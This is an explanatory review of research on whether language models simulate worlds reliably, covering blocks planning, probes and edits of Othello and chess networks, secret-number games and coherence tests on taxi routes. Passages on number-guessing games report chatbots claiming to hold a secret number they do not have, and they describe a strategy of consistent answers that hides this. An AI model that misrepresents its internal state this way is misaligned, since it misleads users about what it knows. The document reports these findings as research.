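# Do large language models simulate the world reliably? Internal state, predicted futures and why rollouts come loose from reality

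## What it means for a language model to simulate a world

A simulator takes a situation and an action and returns the situation that follows. Weather services, flight schools and chess programs all use simulators. Developers trained large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to continue text, but people use them as simulators whenever they ask what will happen if a shop cuts its prices, a robot lifts a cup or a script deletes a folder. The model replies with a fluent account of events, but its fluency doesn't show whether events would really happen that way, step by step. Stating the difference between fluency and accurate simulation exactly requires a few terms from control engineering and from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from reward.

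### States, actions and rollouts

The *state* of a situation is everything about it that matters for what can happen next. An *action* is something an agent does to it. The *dynamics*, or transition rule, give the next state from the present state and the action:

$$s' = T(s, a)$$

When chance plays a part, the rule gives a probability for each possible next state, $T(s' \mid s, a)$. A *world model* is a stand-in for the dynamics, learned by a network or written by a programmer, and used to predict what actions will do.

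Agents rarely see the whole state. They receive *observations*, and under *partial observability* one observation leaves several states possible: a camera above a stack of blocks shows the top block and hides the rest. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, sets out the standard remedy. The agent keeps a *belief state*, a probability $b(s)$ for every state the world might be in, and revises it after each action $a$ and observation $o$:

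$$\bar b(s') = \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s), \qquad b'(s') \propto p(o \mid s')\, \bar b(s')$$

The left-hand equation applies the transition rule to the old belief, and the right-hand one reweights the result by how well each candidate state explains the agent's latest observation. Without new observations, the agent can use only the left-hand equation.

A *rollout* is the sequence of predictions a world model makes when it runs repeatedly, each time on its own last output. After the first step, the model's input is its own prediction, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Prediction is *open-loop* if it continues this way without new observations, and *closed-loop* if it takes in a real observation after each action. In model predictive control, a common closed-loop method, the agent plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first, observes the result, and plans again.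 A planner comparing futures that have not happened yet must predict them open-loop, and for that reason *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) trains its model on its own fed-back predictions rather than on recorded states.

How well a model predicts without new measurements is a poor guide to how well it predicts with them. In *Do Better Imagined Rollouts Mean Better Robot Control?*, Raghavan and Singh (2026) ranked six methods of estimating a robot's state under 24 sensing conditions. In 18 of those conditions, the method with the lowest error over a 20-step rollout without measurements was not the one that worked best in closed-loop driving. For error on replayed trajectories, the same mismatch occurred in only 5. Error over long horizons was still informative when the rollout included regular corrections. The claim that a model predicts twenty steps ahead therefore means little unless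 we also know how often it received new measurements.

A good simulator must do more than predict a single step well. In *Agentic World Modeling*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reserve the word "simulator" for models whose rollouts stay usable over many steps, change in a sensible direction when the action changes, and respect the laws of the domain. A model can meet some of these conditions and fail others. For example, its rollout may be coherent but stay the same whatever the agent does.

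### How a language model writes a future

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, $P(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$. One run of the network from text to probabilities is a *forward pass*. The program picks a token, appends it and runs the network again. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) explains that training starts from random parameters and adjusts them over billions of steps to shrink the gap between the predicted token and the actual one, and that developers then usually tune the model further, for instance on human rankings of its answers. A *chain of thought* is text the model writes before its answer. Each new token depends on all the text before it, so the model can use intermediate results it has written in the chain.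 *Reasoning models* are language models trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain before answering.

On one reading, a language model is already a world model. *From Tokens to States* (2026) defines the state as the text so far, the action as the choice of the next token, and the transition as appending that token. This construction is correct, but since appending a token never goes wrong, all the difficulty lies in a second state, that of the world the text describes.

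### Three blocks

Toy blocks make that other state easy to see. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) gives language models a set of rules that allow one hand four kinds of move. A block is *clear* if nothing sits on it and the hand is not holding it.

| Move | What must hold first | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is on the table and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds X; X is no longer on the table or clear |
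| Put down X | The hand holds X | X is on the table and clear; the hand is empty |
| Stack X on Y | The hand holds X; Y is clear | X is on Y and clear; Y is no longer clear; the hand is empty |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds X; Y is clear; X is no longer on Y or clear |

Block A is on block B, B is on block C, C is on the table, and the hand is empty. The goal is to reverse the tower, so that C is on B and B is on A. This three-block world has only 22 states, and only one move is legal in the starting state. Here are two rollouts in text.

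| Step | Correct rollout | Fluent rollout with an impossible move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack A from B. The hand holds A; B is on C. | Unstack A from B. The hand holds A; B is on C. |
| 2 | Put down A. A and C are on the table; B is on C; the hand is empty. | Unstack B from C. The hand holds B; A and C are on the table. |
| 3 | Unstack B from C. The hand holds B; A and C are on the table. | Stack B on A. B is on A; C is on the table; the hand is empty. |
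| 4 | Stack B on A. B is on A; C is on the table; the hand is empty. | Pick up C. The hand holds C; B is on A. |
| 5 | Pick up C. The hand holds C; B is on A. | Stack C on B. C is on B and B is on A: done. |
| 6 | Stack C on B. C is on B and B is on A: done. | |

The right-hand rollout fails at step 2, where the hand lifts B while still holding A. Block A then appears on the table although nothing put it there. The fault is hard to spot because every state in the column is possible and the last one is the goal. A checker that looked at each state separately would miss the illegal transition. To catch it, the checker has to remember from one line to the next that the hand is full.

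Many chains of thought leave out the states. Hu and Shu (2023), in *Language Models, Agent Models, and World Models*, observed that models asked for a blocks plan typically listed actions without describing the blocks after each one, and they attributed plans that reached invalid states to this omission. Without the states, the faulty plan is "take A off B, take B off C, put B on A, put C on B", which is how most people would say it.

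### Encoding, predicting, using

Disputes over whether language models "have a world model" often run three questions together.

Does the network *encode* the state? After it has processed the third move of the correct rollout, do its internal activations carry the fact that C is now clear, in a form that a *probe* (a small classifier trained on those activations) can read off? Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give this a definition. Let $w$ be the world, $\alpha(w)$ the data that reach the network, and $f_1$ the part of the network up to some inner layer. Let $\varphi(w)$ be a simplified picture of the world, such as a list of which block is on which. The layer contains a world model if some simple function $g$, often a linear one, recovers the picture:

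$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w)$$

The insistence on a simple $g$ matters, because a complicated enough $g$ could do the work itself and the network would get the credit.

Li and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether the network *computes the right next state*. Their definition covers how a state is represented, not the effects of actions. A network could represent the tower perfectly and still get "unstack B from C" wrong. A system could also predict the right next state without representing the current one. Li and colleagues point out that a lookup table of move sequences could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe, and hardly anyone would call the table a model of the game.

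A layer can encode information that later layers don't use, so researchers test whether the network's behaviour depends on an encoded fact by changing it and watching the output. Li and colleagues recount an older case in which researchers found a single neuron in a review-writing network that tracked whether a review was favourable. The network wrote praise when they held the neuron at one value and complaints when they held it at the other. In the blocks example, the test would be to overwrite "C is clear" with "C is covered" and see whether the model still picks up C.

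People often treat evidence on one of these questions as evidence on another. For example, recovering the board state from a network's activations with a probe doesn't show whether the network can predict how a move changes the board. A correct plan is also weak evidence about what the network encodes.

### Tying a rollout to the world

A rollout is *grounded* when something ties its states to the real environment. This can happen in three ways. The first is observation: in a closed loop, the robot looks at the table after each move and discards the state it had predicted. The second is a correct rule, which makes observation unnecessary. Chess and Go have exact rules, as Hu and Shu note, so a program that applies them can simulate many moves ahead without drifting. So can a short program that implements the four block moves. The third is an independent check of the model's prediction. This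 works well for software, because one can run the program and compare its actual behavior with the prediction. Planning researchers also have validators that step through a plan and reject it at the first illegal move.

Observation comes only after the action, which is too late if the action was deleting the folder. A rule can be applied beforehand, but nobody has one for most of what people ask chatbots about. A check detects the error at step 2 of the faulty rollout, but it does not by itself supply the missing "put down A".

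"Grounded" is also used more loosely in this literature. In *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023) had a language model write out the predicted state after each action and described the resulting inference as more grounded. The same model wrote the states and the actions, without any contact with the environment. Writing the states out explicitly makes errors visible and may well prevent some, but the states are grounded only if one of the three ties is also present.

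### An old idea and a present dispute

The idea is older than AI. In 1943 the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of reality and tries out alternatives there before acting. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea into computing. SHRDLU, a program of the late 1960s, answered questions about a hand-coded world of blocks. By the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on such models, declaring that "the world is its own best model" and in effect recommending grounding by observation alone. Around 1990 Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture combined real experience, a learned model and planning in one loop, and in 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber named such learned simulators "world models" in a widely cited paper.

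The term "world model" has since become less precise as its use has spread. Researchers now apply it to video generators, robot controllers and the internals of chatbots. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) finds no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. It distinguishes researchers who want a world model mainly to *understand*, meaning to hold a compact description of the present situation, from those who want it mainly to *predict*. This is roughly the difference between encoding a state and rolling it forward.

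One of two opening positions on language models, the sceptical one, is that they contain no world model. Hao and colleagues wrote in 2023 that these models "lack an internal world model", and pointed to GPT-3, which solved about 1% of a set of blocks problems, compared with 78% for people. Hu and Shu attributed this to training. They argued that text leaves out most of the circumstances in which people wrote it, so a model that learns $P(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$ learns the surface and not the transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$. Yann LeCun, one of the founders of deep learning, thinks a world model needs an entirely new architecture that does not generate its data. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) still makes the sceptical argument, describing the problem as a mismatch of objectives, though it presents its experiment as an illustration and not as a general result about language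 models.

The opposing position is that predicting text well enough forces a network to model whatever produced the text. Millière and Buckner take the argument from the computer scientist Jacob Andreas. Storing the rule "the primes in order" takes less space than storing the numbers needed to continue the series 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17. Likewise, a network that must continue millions of passages about pushed bottles and spilled water may do best by representing bottles and water. Geoffrey Hinton, Ilya Sutskever and Chris Olah have all taken the view that these networks contain something like Craik's small-scale model. The sceptics' formula also obscures Zhu's point that when a text records an observation, then an action, then the next observation, predicting the last part is predicting the result of an action. Ordinary next-token training rewards getting that prediction right.

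Training on text does not necessarily force a model to simulate the world, though. It rewards a model of the world only as far as that improves predictions of the text, and many separate rules of thumb might predict most text well enough. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers mostly find such rules when they look. People also tend to write about actions that somebody took and that made sense at the time, so Zhu warns that ordinary language training guarantees nothing about unfamiliar interventions or long horizons. The sceptical argument is also incomplete, because a network that only predicts tokens might still track blocks, just as a piano can produce harmony although it is a set of hammers and strings. Millière and Buckner call the inference from "only predicts tokens" to "cannot track blocks" the Redescription Fallacy. Neither side can settle the question without experimental evidence.

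Newer models have weakened the sceptics' original evidence. In 2024 Valmeekam and colleagues found that the best ordinary language model solved 62.6% of problems with three to five blocks. O1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved 97.8% of these but only 23.6% of problems with 6 to 20 blocks. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set 360 new planning tasks, including blocks problems with up to 477 blocks, and checked every plan with a validator. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, against 234 for the best conventional planner. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 when random strings replaced every meaningful name.

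Those totals don't measure simulation. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini's written reasoning on blocks problems often followed a well-known method, which is to move every block to the table and then build the goal from the bottom up. The method is sound, and it needs very little memory for the state, because every block is on the table after the first stage, whatever the starting position was. A solver can therefore produce a valid plan of several hundred steps while rarely having to work out the current state.

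## Traces of world state inside the network

A model can produce a valid plan without tracking where the blocks are, so researchers have to examine a network's activations to learn whether it represents the state of the world. Much of what they have learned comes from board games, because a short program can compute the true state of a game from its moves, and researchers can compare that state with the activations.

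### Reading a board with a probe

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 grid. Each new disc must trap a line of opposing discs between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random legal games, each written as a list of squares. The network was never shown the board or the rules. On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because a version trained without any game that opens at C5, which removes a quarter of the game tree, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

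They then used probes to find out whether the network works out the board on its way to a move. Training a probe takes four steps:

1. Run the trained network on many partial games and save the activations at one layer after the last move. In Othello-GPT these form a vector $x$ of 512 numbers.
2. Use an ordinary Othello program to work out what each square really holds at that point.
3. Train a small classifier to predict a square's contents from $x$, leaving the network's own weights alone.
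4. Test the classifier on positions it has not seen, and repeat the exercise on an untrained copy of the network with random weights.

The untrained copy serves as a baseline because a probe's raw accuracy overstates what the network has learned. In Othello, always answering "empty" is right about 53% of the time. Even random weights preserve some information about the moves, and probes on the untrained network were wrong on only 25 to 29% of squares.

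The simplest probe, a linear one, scores each possible answer with a weighted sum of the activations, $p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx)$, where $W$ holds the learned weights. Linear probes did only slightly better on Othello-GPT than on an untrained network, and their error rates never fell below 20%. A probe with a hidden layer had an error rate of 1.7% at Othello-GPT's seventh layer, compared with 26.2% on the untrained network.

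In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes that this result did not convince her, because the activations might hold only a compressed list of the moves, and a powerful enough probe could work out the board from that list. The same kind of probe failed on an untrained network, which partly answers her objection, but it could also have failed because a random network scrambles the list of moves more than a trained one does.

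Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed this worry by training linear probes to predict whether a disc belonged to the player to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"), instead of whether it was black or white. Accuracy rose from 75% to 99.6%. Black moves on every other turn, so a black disc is "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, and a single linear probe can't recover colour from a code that changes each turn. The network already represented the board in a simple form, but the earlier probes were trained to predict the wrong variables. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes more generally that a model's variables need not be the ones we expect. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a state.

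### Editing the board

The board that a probe finds could still be a by-product that later layers don't use. Researchers test this by changing the activations that encode one square while leaving the list of moves unchanged.

Suppose square E6 is white and the researcher wants the network to treat it as black. Li, Hopkins and colleagues ran the network up to a middle layer and adjusted the activations, in small steps, until the probe reported a board $B'$ with a black disc on E6:

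$$x' = x - \alpha\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures the mismatch between the probe's output and $B'$, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer, because those layers also use activations that still encode the old board, which can undo the edit. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on $B'$.

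Li, Hopkins and colleagues counted an error whenever the network predicted an illegal move or missed a legal one. Scored against the edited board, its predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position with the edit and 2.68 without it. On boards that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59, and the network can't have got those moves right by recalling a similar game. With the linear code, the edit becomes a single addition, $x' = x + \alpha p_d$, where $p_d$ is the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty". Nanda and colleagues got 0.10 errors when they flipped a disc this way and 0.02 when they erased one.

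All of these results came from random games. Karvonen (2024) reports in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* that Nanda and colleagues' techniques had worked poorly on an Othello network trained on human play. Karvonen suspected that the human dataset was too small, and trained networks on 16 million human chess games, written out as text and predicted one character at a time. The larger network, with 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. A linear probe choosing among 13 possible contents for each square was right on 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% for an untrained network. If errors were independent across the board's 64 squares, an error rate of 0.4% per square would still put at least one mistake on more than a fifth of boards.

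For the intervention, Karvonen picked a piece the network was about to move and subtracted that piece's vector from the activations, but left the piece in the written game. Without the edit, only about 41% of the network's moves were legal on a board without that piece, mostly because the network kept moving it. With the edit, 92% were legal. Deleting one pawn also made the network's record of the other pawns less distinct.

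The chess network also estimated how good the players were. A probe could tell players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on the untrained network. In games that began with 20 random moves, the network's win rate against a weak setting of the chess engine Stockfish rose from 16.7% to 43.2% when Karvonen added a "high skill" vector to the activations. A player's rating doesn't affect which moves are legal, but it helps predict the next character in the record of a game. Training on this text therefore led the network to track the skill of the players who produced it, as well as the state of the board.

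### One board or many local rules?

Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30, halfway through a game, Othello-GPT often had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the one where the full board became correct. This doesn't quite fit the usual account, summarised in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), in which the network updates its board and then uses it to find the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues suggest that shortcuts become available late in the game, when most remaining empty squares are legal moves anyway. Editing the board in these endgames still changed the predictions as expected, with 0.112 errors on average, so the network probably uses the board and the shortcuts together.

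In 2024 a group of student researchers studied how the network computes the board. According to Mitchell, they found many separate rules, each tied to a small part of the grid. One neuron, for example, implements roughly "if A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's". The rules are sometimes wrong and sometimes contradict each other, but enough of them added together nearly always give the right board. The students conjectured that the network contains no compact procedure for flipping discs. Mitchell compares the network to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets fairly well by adding more and more epicycles, and doubts that the network could easily adapt to a 10×10 board.

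I think the heuristics finding is compatible with the probing results, because the local rules produce the board state that probes read and interventions edit. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a world model requires only that a simple function can recover the state, so by that definition Othello-GPT has one, however it computes the board. It may still lack a general transition rule $T(s, a)$. That matters most in positions the local rules don't cover, and accuracy averaged over typical games would hardly show the gap. Detecting it requires testing whether a model's states are consistent with one another, as researchers later did with a network trained on taxi routes.

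### Objects, boxes and conversations

Othello-GPT was trained only on Othello. For models trained on ordinary text, the closest equivalent to tracking the board is tracking the contents of containers. A story says what each box holds and then describes objects being moved, and the task is to work out where each object is. Early results conflicted. In 2021 Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas found that the activations of two language models at least weakly encoded such situations, but a later study using a harder version of the task got a negative result.

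Li, Cao and Cheung suspected in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?* (NeurIPS 2024) that a model keeps only as much of the state as its task requires. If the task is to count the objects in each box, a network can store the counts and discard the objects' locations. It will count correctly, but it can't predict how the counts will change when somebody moves the key to Box C, because it no longer stores which box the key was in.

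To test this, they built a planning task in which more and less detailed descriptions of the state contain different information. The model must move along a row of containers, grabbing objects and putting them down until they match a target arrangement. In one example, the agent stands at a basket that holds a creature and a letter, and the next useful action is to take the letter. The finest description of this state lists every object's place, which is enough to predict the effect of any action. A coarser one keeps only how much each possible action would help or hurt. The coarsest keeps only what is needed to choose the best action, roughly "the next object is the letter, and it is here", so it omits details such as a crown that is already in the right basket.

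They trained probes for each level on models from the Pythia, Llama, Mistral and Phi families. Models that did the task reasonably well, whether through fine-tuning or better pre-training, tended to encode the goal-related facts but not the full state. Models that performed near chance encoded no level well. The same reasoning casts some doubt on the Othello results. Most of an Othello board can be reconstructed from the list of legal moves, so a network that predicts legal moves has to encode nearly the whole board whether or not training favours general world models.

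These probes read only the activations from which the model predicts its next action. A transformer can also look back at earlier text, where the crown's location is still written, so a fact missing from the last position may still be available when the model needs it to answer a question. The study shows that these models don't carry a complete, updated state forward to the point of action, though they might still be able to rebuild one.

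Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues tested the same ability through behaviour in *PRAGWORLD*, a benchmark presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. They made small edits that can change the facts in short conversations about things like fruit left in a garage. An edit might change "all grapefruits are in the playroom" to "some grapefruits", change "he didn't" to "he did", or swap oranges and watermelons. Seven kinds of edit produced 2,614 altered conversations with yes-or-no questions. A model is "robustly accurate" on a conversation only if it answers correctly for the original and every altered version.

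On the 500 conversations that the researchers edited by hand, no model scored above 49% on this measure, and GPT-3.5 scored 43%. GPT-3.5 answered 71.4% of the original questions correctly and 70.9% of the altered ones, so the edits don't seem to have disrupted an otherwise correct picture of the scene. Since each conversation comes in several versions, scattered errors are enough to lower the stricter score. Some models hardly tracked the scene at all. Llama-3.2-3B mostly answered "no", and was right on 99% of the questions whose answer was "no" and 17% of those whose answer was "yes".

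Vashistha and colleagues also switched off part of one layer at a time in the models. Accuracy fell for some layers but rose for others, which suggests that the latter were adding misleading signals. All ten models in the benchmark are small or old by the standards of 2026, so their scores don't show how well current systems would do. Outside researchers can probe and edit only models whose weights are public, so the internal evidence usually comes from models that lag behind the best ones.

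### A number nobody wrote down

In every test so far, the text contained the information the network needed to work out the state. People can also keep a state in mind without telling anyone, such as a number for a friend to guess. Chatbots will agree to play this game and say they have picked a number.

When a model says it has picked a secret number, the system has very little room to store one. After each message, the program feeds the conversation back to the network. Servers keep some activations between steps in the key-value cache, but Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) point out in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* that the cache is a deterministic function of the text and the weights. Chance enters only when the program picks a token. If the model "chooses" 62 and writes only "I've got one", the text and the cache are the same as if it had "chosen" 17.

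*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) turns this into an impossibility argument. Suppose two secret words both fit the conversation so far, and the next guess calls for a different answer for each. The model's reply depends only on the conversation, which is identical in both cases, so it can't be right in both. This rules out a secret that could have been different given the same text. As far as I can see, it doesn't rule out a secret that the text determines. For example, a model that always chose "apple" when somebody proposed Hangman would never contradict itself.

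Whether models do this is an empirical question, and Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, found a neat way to check. They asked a model to think of a number from 1 to $n$ and then, in separate runs, asked "Is it 1?", "Is it 2?" and so on, 200 times each. If the model holds exactly one number and answers honestly, the probabilities of "yes" must add up to one, whether the number is random or always the same:

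$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(\text{yes} \mid i) = 1$$

With $n = 10$, the total was below 0.05 for 11 of 17 models, which said "no" to practically everything. One version of GPT-4o was not holding one number in general, since its total was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20. With a range of 1 to 10, though, its answers looked like those of a model with a fixed secret. The total was 1.085, with most of the "yes" answers on 7, and with the randomness turned down it said "yes" to 7 about 90% of the time and almost never to anything else. Huang and colleagues think that models answer according to how likely a guess is to be right, with a bias towards 7 that people share.

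Another of their experiments is less convincing. They asked GPT-4o to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions about it, such as whether it is heavier than a cat. It contradicted itself in 86.5% of games. When they gave it the object at every step, along with the correct rankings by size and weight, it still contradicted itself in 72.5%. Most of the contradictions must therefore come from comparing objects incorrectly, not from failing to keep one in mind.

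*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) separates the two causes more cleanly. The experimenters showed Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B ten options, told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE", and later asked which it was. The answers were spread across all ten. When the prompt instead stated which option was the secret, that option got about 99.9% of the answer probability. Over repeated questions, the unwritten "choice" appeared to drift, while the written one did not change. These models are good at keeping a secret when it is in their context, and they have difficulty only when it isn't.

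*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) notes that a model hosting a number-guessing game can hide that it has no secret number by giving answers that fit its earlier ones. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated a perfect version of this strategy for a game in which the player guesses a five-digit number and learns how many digits are right. Games lasted 5.92 guesses on average, exactly as they did when the host had a number, so consistent answers don't prove that a model has a hidden state.

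In practice the strategy is hard to keep up. On 26 November 2026 the researchers played five games against ChatGPT Voice, using a program to track which numbers still fitted its answers. In every game ChatGPT claimed to have a number, then contradicted itself between the fourth and seventh turns. In one game, only 73685 fitted its first six answers, but when the program guessed that number, ChatGPT replied that two digits were right. Five games on one account is a small sample, though the researchers published the transcripts.

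Models keep hidden information more consistent when they have somewhere private to write it down. Baldelli and colleagues ran Hangman games for four turns, then copied each conversation into several branches. In one branch they asked for the secret word, and in the others they asked whether it was a different word that still fitted. Four open-weight models that saw only the public conversation were consistent in 2 to 12% of games. When the system kept their hidden reasoning from turn to turn, they were consistent in 82 to 98%. A short private note, rewritten each turn, worked about as well for most of the models with roughly a tenth of the text. Many chat systems have discarded reasoning after each turn, but Kocakir and Ugurdag report that newer Claude models keep it by default and that OpenAI lets developers keep it.

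A model can fail this test even when it has a place to write. Baldelli and colleagues also ran the test with the model playing a patient whose illness a medical student has to diagnose. With private notes, GPT-OSS 120B stuck to one illness in up to 96% of runs, but Qwen3 32B never exceeded 20% under any arrangement, including the one that kept all of its reasoning. Qwen often revealed the illness during the conversation, which the test counts as a failure even if the answers are consistent.

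## Testing whether the internal model is coherent

A program can pick legal moves nearly all the time while holding no information about the state of the game, as a simple invented game shows. So although Othello-GPT almost never predicts an illegal move, this doesn't prove that the network has learned how its world works.

### A guesser that is nearly always right

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues describe a variant of Connect-4. Two players drop disks into seven columns that each hold $n$ disks, and play continues until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row. The only illegal move is to drop a disk into a full column, so the state is just the seven column heights.

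Now take a "model" that ignores the game and gives every column a probability of 1/7 on every turn. It can go wrong only when some column is full. If $n = 1{,}000$, each column has 1,001 possible heights and only one of them is "full", so the share of states with no full column is

$$\left(\tfrac{1000}{1001}\right)^7 \approx 0.993$$

In all of those states, any guess is legal. The guesser therefore passes a next-move test in more than 99% of states.

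Vafa and colleagues prove that if a model has exactly the right set of legal next moves after every possible sequence, it also has every longer continuation right. Near-perfect accuracy doesn't guarantee this, because the errors may all fall in the few places where two states differ. For example, they describe two Connect-4 boards with the same legal next moves. About $8.8 \times 10^{27}$ sequences of 29 moves are legal on both boards, and a tester who tried only those would never notice if a model confused the two.

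### Compression and distinction

Their alternative applies to any world that a *deterministic finite automaton* can describe, meaning one with finitely many states and no randomness. An automaton has a set of states $Q$, a set of actions $\Sigma$, a starting state $q_0$, a set $F$ of acceptable states and a rule $\delta: Q \times \Sigma \to Q$, which is the transition rule $T(s,a)$ in different notation. An illegal action leads to a "reject" state that no later action can leave, and every other state is acceptable.

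Let $q(s)$ be the state that a sequence of actions $s$ leads to, and let $L^W(q)$ be the set of all continuations that are legal from state $q$. A language model gives almost everything some small probability, so the researchers need a cut-off $\epsilon$, which they set at 1%. The model "accepts" a continuation if each of its tokens clears the cut-off:

$$L^m(s) = \{a_1 \ldots a_k : m(a_{j+1} \mid s\,a_1 \ldots a_j) > \epsilon \ \text{for every } j < k\}$$

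The model has recovered the world if $L^m(s) = L^W(q(s))$ after every legal sequence $s$.

Nobody can check every sequence, but the Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, suggests what to check instead. In the smallest automaton for a given set of legal sequences, no two states allow exactly the same continuations. An outside observer can therefore identify a state by the continuations it allows, which leads to two tests.

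*Compression* checks whether the model treats two histories alike when they end in the same state. If $q(s_1) = q(s_2)$, then $L^m(s_1)$ should equal $L^m(s_2)$. In practice, the test samples 30 complete continuations from the model after $s_1$ and checks whether every token also meets the cut-off after $s_2$. If any token fails, the pair scores zero.

*Distinction* checks whether the model separates two histories that end in different states. The researchers look at the *boundary*, $B^W(q_1, q_2)$, which contains the shortest continuations that are legal from $q_1$ but not from $q_2$. The model has a boundary of its own, $B^m(s_1, s_2)$, made up of the shortest continuations that it accepts after $s_1$ but not after $s_2$. Recall is the share of the true boundary that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's boundary that really does separate the states:

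$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B^W(q_1,q_2) \cap (L^m(s_1) \setminus L^m(s_2))|}{|B^W(q_1,q_2)|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|B^m(s_1,s_2) \cap (L^W(q_1) \setminus L^W(q_2))|}{|B^m(s_1,s_2)|}$$

The Connect-4 guesser shows why one test isn't enough. Because it treats all histories alike, its compression score is perfect but its distinction recall is zero.

### Taxi rides through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues then applied the tests to the streets of Manhattan, which are easy to draw. They turned New York taxi rides into short texts, each with a starting intersection, a destination, a list of compass directions such as "N NE E" and an end marker. Their version of Manhattan has 4,580 intersections connected by 9,846 streets. They trained transformers from scratch to predict the next direction, without showing them a map.

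The routes were of three kinds: shortest paths (120 million tokens), shortest paths after random changes to street lengths to imitate traffic (1.7 billion tokens), and random walks (4.7 billion tokens).

| Training routes | Top prediction is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
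| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three trained networks look excellent by the usual measures, shown in the first two columns of figures. The shortest-paths network found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of intersections, but it failed the compression test for nine states out of ten.

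The failure has practical consequences. As a network wrote out a route, the researchers sometimes replaced its chosen turn with another legal one, as a road closure might, always leaving a way to reach the destination. The table shows the share of routes that stayed valid when the replacement turns were random.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
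| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

The researchers also tried to reconstruct the street map implied by the routes of the network trained on random walks, using 6,400 pairs of intersections. Their algorithm used real streets where possible and added a false one only when a route required it. The resulting map had streets labelled "north-west" that ran east, and flyovers that crossed other streets. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the network's own error rate. The map from those routes looked much more like Manhattan, which suggests that random errors alone did not explain the network's map.

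Random-walk training still made a large difference. It raised compression from 0.10 or less to 0.50, made distinction almost perfect, and let the network cope with detours on half its turns. This is probably because efficient routes rarely double back, so a network trained on them hardly ever sees what happens after a wrong turn. The random-walk network also had the most training data, which could explain part of the gap. But the noisy-paths network had the same 1.5 billion parameters and more than a third as many training tokens, and it scored only 0.05 for compression, so the amount of data probably doesn't explain all of it. The same contrast appears in Othello, where Othello-GPT, trained on random games, scored 0.98 for compression and a version trained on championship games scored 0.00.

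Training on random data does not guarantee a coherent model, though. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess networks and played them against opponents that made only legal moves but tried to provoke illegal replies. All of the networks made illegal moves in some games. The most effective opponent chose whichever move made an illegal reply most likely, and a network trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 97% of its games against it. Against an opponent that moved at random, the same network made an illegal move in 67% of games, while one trained on 16 million human games did so in only 11%. The human-trained network may simply have won sooner, which would have left it fewer chances to make an illegal move.

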